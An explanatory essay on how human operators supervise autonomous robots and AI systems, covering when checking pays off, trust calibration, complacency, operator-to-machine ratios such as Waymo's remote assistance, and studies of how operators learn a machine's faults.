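# How human supervision of autonomous systems depends on what operators know about machine competence

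## What supervising an autonomous system involves and what knowing its competence means

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, monitors its work and intervenes when needed. The term comes from the workplace, where a manager gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) applied the idea to aircraft, ships, power stations, undersea vehicles and factory robots. Supervisory control of AI systems is now often called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, by monitoring the system and intervening where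 judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

The person who does this work is the operator, or supervisor. People often call the machine autonomous, but *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) points out that no machine performs well in every task and situation. Its example is a home thermostat, which works well on its own indoors but was not meant for an Antarctic winter.

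An operator might sit several kilometres from a ground robot that carries supplies along rough tracks. The robot can plan a route and drive itself, but the operator can also steer it by hand over a video link.

### The supervisor's job

The operator starts by giving the robot a destination and some limits, such as staying off a bridge or arriving before dark. While it drives, the operator watches the video, the map and the battery reading. If the wheels seem to be turning faster than the robot is moving, the operator has to decide whether it is in trouble and whether to intervene, because a robot that spins its wheels for ten seconds may well free itself. The operator can make a small correction, such as setting a new waypoint, or take over the steering. Afterwards, the operator slightly raises or lowers their estimate of how well the robot handles that kind of ground and plans the next trip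 accordingly.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe supervision as a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosing problems as a separate step, which seems right because an operator can see that a robot has stopped without knowing why. Operators make small adjustments almost at once, within the monitoring step, but what they learn feeds back into planning only at long intervals. An operator may therefore keep a mistaken opinion of the robot for weeks, even while correcting its bad turns within seconds.

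The operator's knowledge of the robot affects which trips they assign, how closely they watch, what they count as odd, and how long they wait before stepping in. This knowledge matters most at the handover, when the robot reaches the limit of its abilities and a person has to take control. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe transfer depends on the person already being aware of the situation. An operator who looks up only when the robot stops has to work out where it is before doing anything useful.

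### Competence is more than a success rate

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines a machine's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of it if it is to carry out tasks to a desired standard. A robot that always arrives by nightfall is therefore competent if nightfall is the deadline, but not if it is carrying blood needed sooner for a transfusion. Competence is how well a machine can meet a required standard on a given task in given conditions. Reliability is a cruder measure, the share of cases in which the machine succeeds, averaged over some set of conditions.

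Suppose two robots each complete 90 of 100 trips. One has a loose connector that cuts out at random, on about one trip in ten. The other gets stuck whenever it meets mud but never otherwise, and ten of its trips crossed mud. The robots are equally reliable, but the second robot's operator can catch every failure by watching only the ten muddy trips, while the first robot's operator has no reason to watch one trip over another. When the rainy season comes and half the trips cross mud, the first robot's success rate stays at 90%, but the second's drops to 50%, although nothing about the robot itself has changed.

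An operator may therefore have three kinds of knowledge about a machine's competence. The average success rate is the easiest to state but goes out of date soonest. Knowing the competence boundary, the conditions beyond which the machine no longer meets the standard, helps the operator know what to watch for. But the operator may know that mud stops the robot and still be unable to tell, on a grainy video feed, whether the brown patch ahead is wet. If half of such patches turn out to be mud, the robot has a 50% chance of crossing this one, whatever its average success rate. To decide whether to take the controls, the operator needs to know the chance of success on the current task, which some machines are designed to estimate.

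An average can also mislead about the conditions it covers. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Gans compares what a generative AI system knows to a row of pylons under a bridge, with planks that sag more on longer spans. Spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the 5-metre average, but should refuse it because the average underfoot is too long. A walker who can see the pylons can do better than accepting or refusing the whole bridge, by using the short spans and avoiding the long ones.

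In the full model the pylons stand at random, with density λ. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. At a distance d into a gap of length X, the uncertainty of the system's answer (its variance) is d(X − d)/X, which is zero at a pylon and greatest in the middle. Adding pylons shortens the gaps but leaves them just as uneven relative to their average length. These results follow from the model's assumptions, one of which is that tasks fall evenly along the bridge. An operator who already avoids the worst areas will meet fewer long gaps than the model predicts. Still, anyone who tests a robot once on each stretch of track and counts every stretch equally will underestimate its failure rate over the whole track if the bad stretches are the long ones.

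### Knowing the record and checking the work

Knowing how competent a system is does not guarantee that the operator can tell a good result from a bad one. Suppose a robot reports that it has reached the right building in a village. An engineer who ran its trials may know that it picks the wrong building one time in twenty but be unable to tell from the video whether this is the right one. A village resident who has never seen the test results could recognize the building at a glance.

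*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that organisations usually recruit either subject experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or people trained to spot AI failures. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses from brain scans while a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the AI tool's performance. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are and on the overseer's ability to identify them. A machine's test record doesn't make errors easier to detect or give the overseer that ability. The radiologist can use it to decide which scans deserve a second look, but still has to read those scans.

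### Why a machine is harder to judge than a colleague

People judge their colleagues' competence quickly and fairly well. Someone who can reverse a trailer into a narrow yard can probably be trusted to drive a van unsupervised. In a 2023 interview quoted by Israelsen and colleagues, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that people's "models for generalizing from a performance to a competence" do not carry over to AI systems. Brooks has written elsewhere that a program's competence may be far narrower than any person's could be. A robot that can cross a boulder field might stop at a patch of tall grass because its sensors register the grass as a wall. Human drivers don't have this weakness, so an operator is unlikely to think to ask about it.

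According to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), human abilities rest on shared processes, such as common sense and monitoring one's own work, so an observer can infer one ability from another. The paper proposes that current AI systems lack some of these processes, so their errors differ from human errors in number and are also of types that people do not expect.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's expectations about another. They asked survey participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such cases across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. When participants did, the change could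 be in the wrong direction. For example, those who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly grew more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong.

The team scored eight models on how well such beliefs matched what the models could do. For a user content with a better-than-even chance of a right answer, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. For a user who demanded 99% confidence, it scored lowest, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the small model Alpaca, because its wider abilities led people to expect too much of it. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is slight, the scoring used a trained predictor of people's beliefs instead of new participants, and all eight models are now old. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same unevenness in leading systems, which excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

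Being wrong about a machine's limits also differs from being unsure of them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) separates the two, as how well a user's expectations match a tool's actual abilities and how clearly the user perceives those abilities. An unsure operator has a reason to keep watching that a confidently wrong operator lacks.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

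Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act, or accepting its output, without doing the task oneself. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but circumstances often prevent operators from acting on that intention. An operator may trust a robot but drive it by hand because setting up the automatic route takes too long, or distrust it but let it drive itself because another task is more urgent. Operators' behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what they think of the machine.

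Calibration is the match between trust and the machine's actual capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities. Their example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

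Trust that is right on average can still be of little use. Lee and See distinguish resolution, which is how far trust changes when capability does, from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. An operator who trusts the robot "about 90%" in every season is well calibrated over the year, but this trust has poor specificity because it doesn't change when it rains. A success rate supports this general kind of trust. To lower trust at the right moment, the operator needs to know the competence boundary and have some view of the ground ahead.

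The early Mars rovers were distant ground robots under close human control. Bradshaw and colleagues write that NASA did not fully trust the rovers' capacity for autonomous action and micromanaged them through a sizeable team of engineers, which they call under-reliance. That may be fair, but operators also supervise a robot closely when failure would be serious, and nobody could reach a rover on Mars to free a stuck wheel.

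Trust also has a part that has little to do with skill. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a study in which 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into groups they chose themselves. The words formed five clusters: reliable and competent, which make up performance trust, and ethical, transparent and benevolent, which make up moral trust. When people rate an actual robot or person, the five scores tend to rise and fall together, and statistical analysis typically yields only two factors, so the evidence for the two broad types of trust is stronger than the evidence for the five clusters.

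Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, shows how performance trust and moral trust can diverge. A targeting system that capably and reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but takes no account of civilians nearby, would earn performance trust but deserve no moral trust. A system whose safeguards make it strike less reliably might still be the better one. Information about competence bears mainly on performance trust, but the line between the two kinds of trust depends on the standard for competence. If that standard counts a strike that ignores civilians as a failure, the first system is incompetent.

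### The claim to be tested

A common argument for giving operators information about a machine's competence is that they can then focus their supervision on its weak areas and leave it alone elsewhere. Without this information, they must oversee its actions one by one. Sheridan and Hennessy made an early version of this argument in 1984. They wrote that an operator who does not perceive a system as trustworthy may spend much more time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point will prefer to do the task by hand. They added that this behaviour depends on the operator's perception, whether or not that perception is accurate.

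Knowing a system's competence helps an operator choose what to watch only if the system's failures follow a pattern the operator can foresee. The operator of the robot with the loose connector can know its exact success rate and still have no reason to watch the third trip rather than the eighth. Selective checking must also be less of a burden than the failures it prevents.

Caution requires operators who don't know how competent a machine is to supervise it closely, but people are not always cautious. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 finding that relative novices may hand a task to a computer algorithm even when readily available evidence shows that they could do it better and faster themselves. Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. For example, an operator with one screen for monitoring six robots may leave all of them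 unsupervised, even if one has never been tested.

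## How an estimate of competence sets the amount of supervision

An operator who checks a machine's action gives up some time for a chance of catching a mistake. The check is worth making when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss that the operator can still prevent by catching it, and c is the loss from making the check. If the supply robot is already in a ditch, checking the video may shorten the delay but cannot undo the damage, so L excludes the damage. The operator's estimate of the machine's competence enters the rule as p, so a wrong estimate leads to too much checking or too little.

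### Checking only the hard cases

Suppose the robot makes 100 routing decisions in a week, and 5 of them are wrong. A check takes one minute and always catches an error, and each missed error wastes 30 minutes. An operator who knows only the 5% average expects a check to save 0.05 × 1 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes. This estimate is the same for every decision, so the operator checks all 100 and spends 100 minutes. With no checks, the errors would waste 150 minutes.

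Now suppose the operator also knows that 4 of the 5 errors fall among 20 decisions that are easy to recognise as hard, such as those about muddy ground. Each of these has a 20% chance of error, so checking it saves 6 minutes on average. The other 80 decisions contain one error, a chance of 1.25% each, so checking one saves about 22 seconds on average but takes a minute. The operator therefore checks only the 20 hard decisions and accepts one expected miss. The checks take 20 minutes, four-fifths less than before, and the expected miss adds 30 minutes. The total is 50 minutes, half of what it was.

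If a check takes one minute and a missed error loses 30, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. Knowing where errors are likely helps because the operator can check only the decisions above that threshold. If a missed error loses more or less than 30 minutes, the threshold changes, and the same knowledge has a different effect.

| Loss per missed error | Operator knows only the 5% average | Operator knows which 20 decisions are hard |
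|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 checks, total cost 15 minutes | 0 checks, total cost 15 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0 checks, total cost 50 minutes | 20 checks, total cost 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 100 checks, total cost 100 minutes | 20 checks, total cost 50 minutes |
| 100 minutes | 100 checks, total cost 100 minutes | 100 checks, total cost 100 minutes |

When a missed error wastes 10 minutes, an operator who knows the robot's hard cases checks more than one who knows only its average reliability, because the average hides a group of decisions worth checking. For this robot, knowing the hard cases reduces checking only if a missed error wastes between 20 and 80 minutes. Above 80 minutes, even the easy decisions are worth checking, so both operators check the same amount. Where a mistake could kill someone, a machine has to be extremely reliable on its easy cases before anyone can safely stop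 checking them.

Checking is also worthwhile only if it catches enough errors. If checks caught only half the errors, as people's checks often do, the operator who knows only the average would save 0.75 minutes per check in the 30-minute case and would do better not to check.

### What uncertainty adds to the work

For a single decision, the rule gives an operator no reason to watch a machine more closely just because it is unfamiliar. As long as losses add up, only the operator's average estimate of the error rate p matters, however unsure the operator is of it. Suppose one operator knows that the robot errs 5% of the time, and another thinks that its error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The second operator's average is also 5%, so both expect a check to save 1.5 minutes, and both should check.

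Operators who don't know how competent a machine is still have extra work, but for other reasons. An operator who can't tell hard decisions from easy ones has to treat them all the same way, which added 50 minutes in the example above.

An operator may also need to check a machine's decisions to learn how reliable it is. Suppose an operator thinks there is a three-in-four chance that a new robot is good and errs 1% of the time, and a one-in-four chance that it is bad and errs 9% of the time. The average error rate is 3%, so a check saves 0.9 minutes, slightly less than the minute it takes. But over 1,000 decisions, never checking would lose 900 minutes on average. An operator who knew which kind of robot it was would leave the good one unchecked, losing 300 minutes to errors, and check every decision by the bad one, which would take 1,000 minutes, for an average of 475. Fifty early checks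 take about 5 minutes more than they save, but they would usually show which kind of robot it is, because in fifty decisions the bad robot typically makes four or five errors and the good one makes at most one. Early checking is less worthwhile if the machine will soon be retired or if its errors would be discovered anyway.

Irreversible losses are another reason for care, because two can do more than twice the harm of one. Suppose a village can manage without one delivery but not without two. If the robot is known to fail on 5% of trips, independently, the chance that two deliveries both fail is 0.25%. If its failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the expected number of failures is the same, but the chance of losing both deliveries rises to 0.41%, because the same failure rate applies to both trips. Here the operator's doubt about the failure rate is a reason for more supervision,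 even on the first trip.

### Correcting an operator who trusts too much

Sheridan and Hennessy argued that distrust makes operators spend time on low-level checks. Their argument concerned operators who underestimate a machine, and better information reduces the workload of such operators. If the robot errs 1% of the time but its operator believes it errs 5% of the time, the operator spends 100 minutes on unnecessary checks. With the correct estimate, the operator stops checking and loses 30 minutes to the one expected error.

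Correcting an overtrusting operator's estimate, by contrast, increases the supervisory load. Suppose the robot errs 5% of the time and the operator believes it errs 1% of the time. A check then seems to save only 0.3 minutes, so the operator checks nothing and loses 150 minutes to errors. If someone corrects the estimate to 5%, the operator starts checking everything. The total time spent on checks and errors falls from 150 minutes to 100, but the supervisory load rises from zero to 100 minutes. If the operator also learns which decisions are hard, the load rises only to 20 minutes and the total falls to 50. The correction reduces the total time either way, so it is worth making, but not as a way to reduce supervision.

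### How often to look, and what counts as complacency

Many machines work continuously, so their operators have to decide how often to check them. Suppose a robot gets stuck about once in every 100 minutes of driving, a glance at its video takes the operator half a minute, and a minute that the robot sits unnoticed counts the same as a minute of the operator's time. An operator who looks every T minutes will find a stuck robot after T/2 minutes on average. The time lost per minute of driving is then 0.5/T for the glances plus 0.01 × T/2 for the delays. The sum is smallest when T = √(2 × 0.5/0.01) = 10 minutes.

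If the robot got stuck only once in 400 minutes, the best interval would be 20 minutes. A machine that fails a quarter as often therefore needs half as many looks. Moderate mistakes about competence waste fairly little time in this setting. Checking the first robot every 20 minutes instead of every 10 raises the total time lost from 6 to 7.5 minutes an hour, and so does checking it every 5 minutes.

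An operator who checks robots on the best possible schedule still finds a stuck one 5 minutes late on average, and sometimes nearly 10. Moray and Inagaki (2000) built their account of complacency on this fact. They argued that operators are complacent only if they sample a machine less often than the best schedule requires. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because an operator with limited attention will miss some failures even when sampling perfectly. The operator who checks only the 20 hard decisions misses one error in five without doing anything wrong. In a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance reproduces in *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki write that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor system design.

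To apply this test, an investigator must work out the best schedule and compare it with what the operator did. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does so for a flight simulation in which people did several tasks at once while a machine handled one of them. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Applied to data from earlier experiments, it showed that people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

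The model's best schedule was also the same at every level of automation reliability. The checking rule can give the same result, even though it depends heavily on p. In the first example, error rates of 5% and 25% both call for checking every decision, because both are above the 3.3% threshold. When a missed failure would do serious harm and a glance takes little effort, a large improvement in a machine may leave the right amount of monitoring unchanged.

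Accident investigators have used the word "complacency" much more freely. Aerossurance describes a British rail investigation into near misses between trains and track workers, which reviewed incidents since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" classed as a factor in 75% of them. Aerossurance warns that the term may have served as a convenient label. Near Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back along a line with trains running, met no trouble, and assumed the same walk would be safe after lunch. That does look like complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense, since one uneventful walk is very little evidence about the risk and someone could have been killed.

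Aerossurance also reports a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to replace the label with two questions about whether the person saw the risk and, if so, whether they accepted it. In terms of the checking rule, someone who missed the risk had too low a value for p, while someone who accepted it judged the loss smaller or the precaution more burdensome. Better information about competence would help only the person who missed the risk. If an operator checks every 20 minutes because the manual understates the failure rate, that schedule is the best one for the figure supplied, and the manual needs correcting.

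### What happens when the stakes rise

If L goes up and nothing else changes, the rule requires more checks. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, tested how people respond to higher stakes in a US Air Force-funded study at George Mason University. Thirty people each received $50 and played a seven-minute air defence simulation. Participants who scored below a set standard lost $10 in the low-risk group and $40 in the high-risk group. Each participant used four drones to guard one zone, while an automated partner used four more to guard the zone beside it. Participants could also cross into the partner's zone to shoot down enemies.

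The scoring discouraged needless help. An enemy of the more valuable type earned 50 points if the partner destroyed it in its own zone, but only 30 if the participant destroyed it there. If the enemy reached the no-fly zone, the score fell by 30 points. Leaving the enemy to a partner that fails with probability p is therefore worth 50(1 − p) − 30p = 50 − 80p points on average. A participant who was certain to hit the target, and had nothing more valuable to do, should have stepped in only if p was above 25%. The points for the less valuable enemies give the same threshold.

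People in the high-risk group intervened more often and let fewer enemies into the no-fly zone, but they did not score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that when the stakes are high, operators may rely on automation too little and add to their own workload unnecessarily.

The high-risk group had fewer incursions, so it did better if the goal is to keep enemies out. This is evidence against describing its extra work as done "unnecessarily". That work went unrewarded partly because kills in the partner's zone earned fewer points. More enemies also got through on the partner's side than on the participant's, so participants had some reason to help. With thirty people, a modest difference in score could easily have gone undetected.

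Shaw treats the number of interventions as a measure of low trust, but people may have tried harder to protect $40 than $10. The larger stake doesn't change the 25% figure, which is calculated only from points, but it changes how much effort a point is worth. It may also make people prefer a guaranteed 30 points to a gamble on 50. To show that high stakes lower trust, an experimenter would have to ask people how likely they thought the partner was to fail.

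### One operator and several machines

When one person supervises several machines, an estimate of competence also affects how many machines that person can take on. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. A robot with 9 minutes of neglect time and 1 minute of interaction time takes up 1 minute in every 10, or a tenth of the operator's attention. The operator can therefore run ten of them. This number is the fan-out:

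fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A robot's true neglect time depends on the robot and its surroundings, but the operator acts on a belief about it. Olsen and Goodrich note that users who do not trust a robot intervene much sooner. If an operator is unsure of the robots above and leaves each one alone for only 2 minutes at a time, and each visit still takes a minute, the operator can run 2 ÷ 1 + 1 = 3 robots.

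Another operator believes that the neglect time is 19 minutes and takes on 20 robots. Each robot gets a minute of attention, works acceptably for 9 minutes, and then runs below standard for 10 minutes before the operator returns to it. At any moment, about ten of the 20 are working acceptably. The operator could have kept as many working acceptably by running only ten robots, without another ten running below standard.

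All three operators are busy every minute of the day, though the one who knows the true neglect time gets far more work from the robots than the doubtful operator. Knowing the machines' competence would give that operator free time only if the employer kept the number of robots at three, which would need attention for 3 minutes in every 10. An employer who pays for supervision by the hour has a reason to add robots instead.

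In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tried to measure these quantities with simulated robots searching a maze. They first measured neglect time without users, by placing a robot at random with a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. The results were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that users often redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, and gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them to work out small problems alone. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and so depends on the user's caution as well as the robot's ability.

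Eight people then competed for cash prizes in races, each with 18 robots, more than anyone could use. When obstacles filled 35% of the maze, each person kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots active, 2.9 of a type that could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 of a type that could plan a path around them. When obstacles filled 22%, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. People could thus keep nearly twice as many of the same robots active on easier ground, so a ratio of robots to people that is safe in one place may be too high in another. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, cut the average for the planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0.

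These simulated robots never crashed, and Olsen and Wood expected operators to trust real ones less and so attend to them more often. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing a robot down, because a slower robot takes longer to run into trouble. Olsen and Wood's slowest robots did have the highest fan-out, so a high fan-out does not prove that more work is getting done.

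### Machines that wait

An operator who is helping one robot cannot help another, and may not notice that the other needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the robots above waits 2 minutes for attention, the fan-out falls from 10 to 4 (9 ÷ 3 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell present this result as an upper limit on the number of robots an operator can manage, and cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Even with no waiting, a 70% limit would reduce the ten robots to seven.

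Twelve people, nine of whom had some piloting experience, supervised four drones on a simulated mission. Each person flew one session with 7 events that required a change of plan and another with 13. The drones followed set routes to their targets, and the operator had to change plans when threats appeared and, in most versions of the software, to arm and fire the weapons. On average, a drone in trouble waited 81.5 seconds for a solution once the operator had turned to it, 35 seconds in a queue behind other drones, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not realised that anything was wrong. This last kind of delay made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by between 36% and 67%, depending on the version of the software.

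The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators did worst with a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work. They fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four versions is weak evidence, but failure to notice problems was the largest source of delay throughout.

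Cummings and Mitchell counted a delay as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else. Those operators had time to help but did not know which drone needed it. The formula counts their idle minutes as work, which makes sense for setting a safe number of drones but hides the cause of the delay. The operators could not have used a drone's average neglect time to tell which of the four had just flown into a threat area. They needed to see the current state of each drone, or to have drones that could alert them when they needed help. Cummings and Mitchell note that people also lose track of a situation when they are bored, so giving operators less to do might not have helped.

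### What the formula leaves out

Crandall and Cummings (2007) state that their work on robot teams applies when the robots are alike and do independent tasks. Rain that strands all ten supply robots at once breaks the independence condition. If each robot needs a minute of help, the last one waits 9 minutes and the average wait is 4.5, although neither the neglect time in dry weather nor the interaction time has changed. An operator who relied on average neglect and interaction times would have had no warning. Robots that work as a swarm also break this condition, but in a way that can help the operator. If one command can redirect fifty drones, the operator needs far less time per drone, but a wrong belief about what the drones can do then affects all fifty.

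According to Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, 2010), the usual measure also ignores false alarms, which take up the operator's time without improving any robot's performance. The formula has a single cut-off for acceptable performance, so a robot that is slightly late counts the same as one heading for a cliff. The checking rule accounts for this difference in severity through L. An operator with more requests than time should first handle those with the largest p × d × L per minute spent.

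### Ratios in experiments and on the road

Cummings and Mitchell report that operators in earlier simulations controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles, depending on how much the machines did on their own. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe an experiment in which operators redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the pace was slow or fast. Air traffic studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

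Driverless taxis now run at much higher ratios of vehicles to operators. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Not every vehicle is on the road at once, so each agent covers fewer in practice. Weekly totals give a better idea of the workload. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the vehicles give more than 400,000 rides, so even agents who were never idle would average less than two minutes per ride.

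The ratio is not directly comparable with those in the drone and missile experiments. Waymo's agents advise the cars but do not drive them, whereas the people in the experiments had to find the problems themselves. A car that is waiting for advice can often stand still, while a missile keeps flying, so a delay usually does less harm with taxis, although a stopped car can block an ambulance. The ratio also depends on how often the cars need help, which cannot be inferred from the number of agents alone. A company could employ few agents because its cars rarely need help or because it lets them wait.

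Regulators have sometimes set the ratio of operators to vehicles. A commentary in Human Progress (2026) says China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, out of concern for safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and has since relaxed the rule. A ratio chosen partly to protect jobs is not a good guide to how competent officials thought the cars were.

In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven driverless-vehicle companies with 14 questions about their remote staff, including how often they intervene, what qualifications they have, and how long signals take to travel between them and the vehicles (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). His office argues that a vehicle with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup. The checking rule supports the same conclusion, because the remote agent must now catch mistakes that a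 driver on board would have caught. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey later accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" and urged federal safety officials to investigate. An outsider who knew how often agents intervene, how long each intervention lasts, and how long cars wait for help could estimate whether an agent responsible for 43 vehicles would have any spare time on a day with unusually many interventions.

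## Learning a machine's competence by working with it

Operators who work with a machine every day see some of its successes and failures and revise their opinion of it. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied how this happens in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave a pump on automatic or set its flow by hand, and they rated how much they trusted the pump. Their ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

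When operators distrusted one function of a component, they came to distrust its other functions too, but not independent components elsewhere in the plant. That seems sensible, since two functions of one pump may well share a faulty part. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 students in Japan, three of whom let the plant crash and were left out of the analysis. The pump could deliver exactly what the operator asked for, always deliver 10% too much, or err at random, and its display could be wrong in similar ways. A randomly wrong display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100. Pumps that always delivered too much led to lower production scores than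 pumps that erred at random, but the type of pump error made no significant difference to overall trust. These operators apparently reacted more to errors they could see on the screen than to errors that reduced their output, although nine people are too few to rule out a smaller reaction to the pump errors.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this repeat as failed. The two studies disagree mainly about how trust develops. Muir and Moray found that faith in the pump's ability to cope with future situations best predicted trust at first, followed by dependability (how far operators could count on the pump to do its job) and finally predictability. Lee found that dependability was the best predictor at every stage. Muir and Moray also found that errors in the pump's output affected overall trust, but Lee did not. A less serious difference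 is that ratings of the pump's "competence" predicted trust best in Muir and Moray's study, while ratings of its "responsibility" did in Lee's. Both ratings were about how well the pump worked, and people's answers to them were correlated. The competence question was whether the pump produced the requested flow, and the responsibility question was whether it did the task it was designed for.

### How far one failure should move an estimate

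Failures usually lower trust more than successes raise it. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* lists this as one of three regular findings. The other two are that trust at one moment depends heavily on trust just before, and that trust stabilizes as people get used to a system.

Operators are often right to react more strongly to a failure than to a success. The new robot from the earlier example has a three-in-four chance of being good (1% errors) and a one-in-four chance of being bad (9% errors). One success lowers the chance that it is bad from 25% to about 23%, while one failure raises it to 75%, because a bad robot is nine times as likely to fail. The operator's estimate of the error rate falls from 3% to 2.9% after a success but jumps to 7% after a failure. After that failure, it would take about 26 successes in a row to bring the estimate back to 3%.

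An operator who already has a long record of the robot's performance should react much less to a failure than one who doesn't, since one more failure hardly changes the average. The cause of the failure also matters. If the robot gets stuck in mud, and the operator already knew that mud stops it, the operator learns little from the failure about how the robot will do on gravel.

Trust can recover faster than the evidence seems to justify. *How Can I Trust You?* reports a driving experiment in which the automation failed twice early in the drive for a group of 20 people, who rated their trust repeatedly. Their trust dropped after the first failure but was already rising 10 seconds after the second ended. Ten seconds of normal driving is very little evidence that a fault has gone away. But a rating given so soon after a scare may partly reflect relief, and the driver's longer-term opinion of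 the car could be different.

### Learning the faults of an armed robot

Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007), in *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, studied operators getting to know an armed ground robot in a simulation. Twelve people aged 18 to 25, most of them experienced gamers, trained for about an hour and a half. Their robot then had to make a route safe by killing six attackers. It aimed and fired by itself, with low, medium or high firing competence, and each person ran five missions at each level. At the low level it almost always missed unless the operator stepped in, for example by driving it closer to the enemy. The researchers told operators to take over only when this would shorten the mission.

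On their first missions with the poor robot, people took a long time and reported a heavy workload. By the fifth, they finished faster and reported the same workload as with the better robots. The robot had not improved, so the gain came from what the operators had learned. This is some of the most direct evidence that knowing a machine's weaknesses makes it easier to supervise. The workload ratings measured how demanding the work felt, so they don't show whether operators supervised less. Someone who has learned to drive the robot forward right away may intervene just as often, but with less strain.

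Trust in the least competent robot rose from 58 to 78, while trust in the medium- and high-competence robots stayed at around 85 and 90. Freedy and colleagues suggest that once operators know a robot will make mistakes, they trust it to make them. An operator might also rate a robot 78 because they think they can get the job done with it. Either way, a high rating doesn't prove that an operator expects the robot to hit its target.

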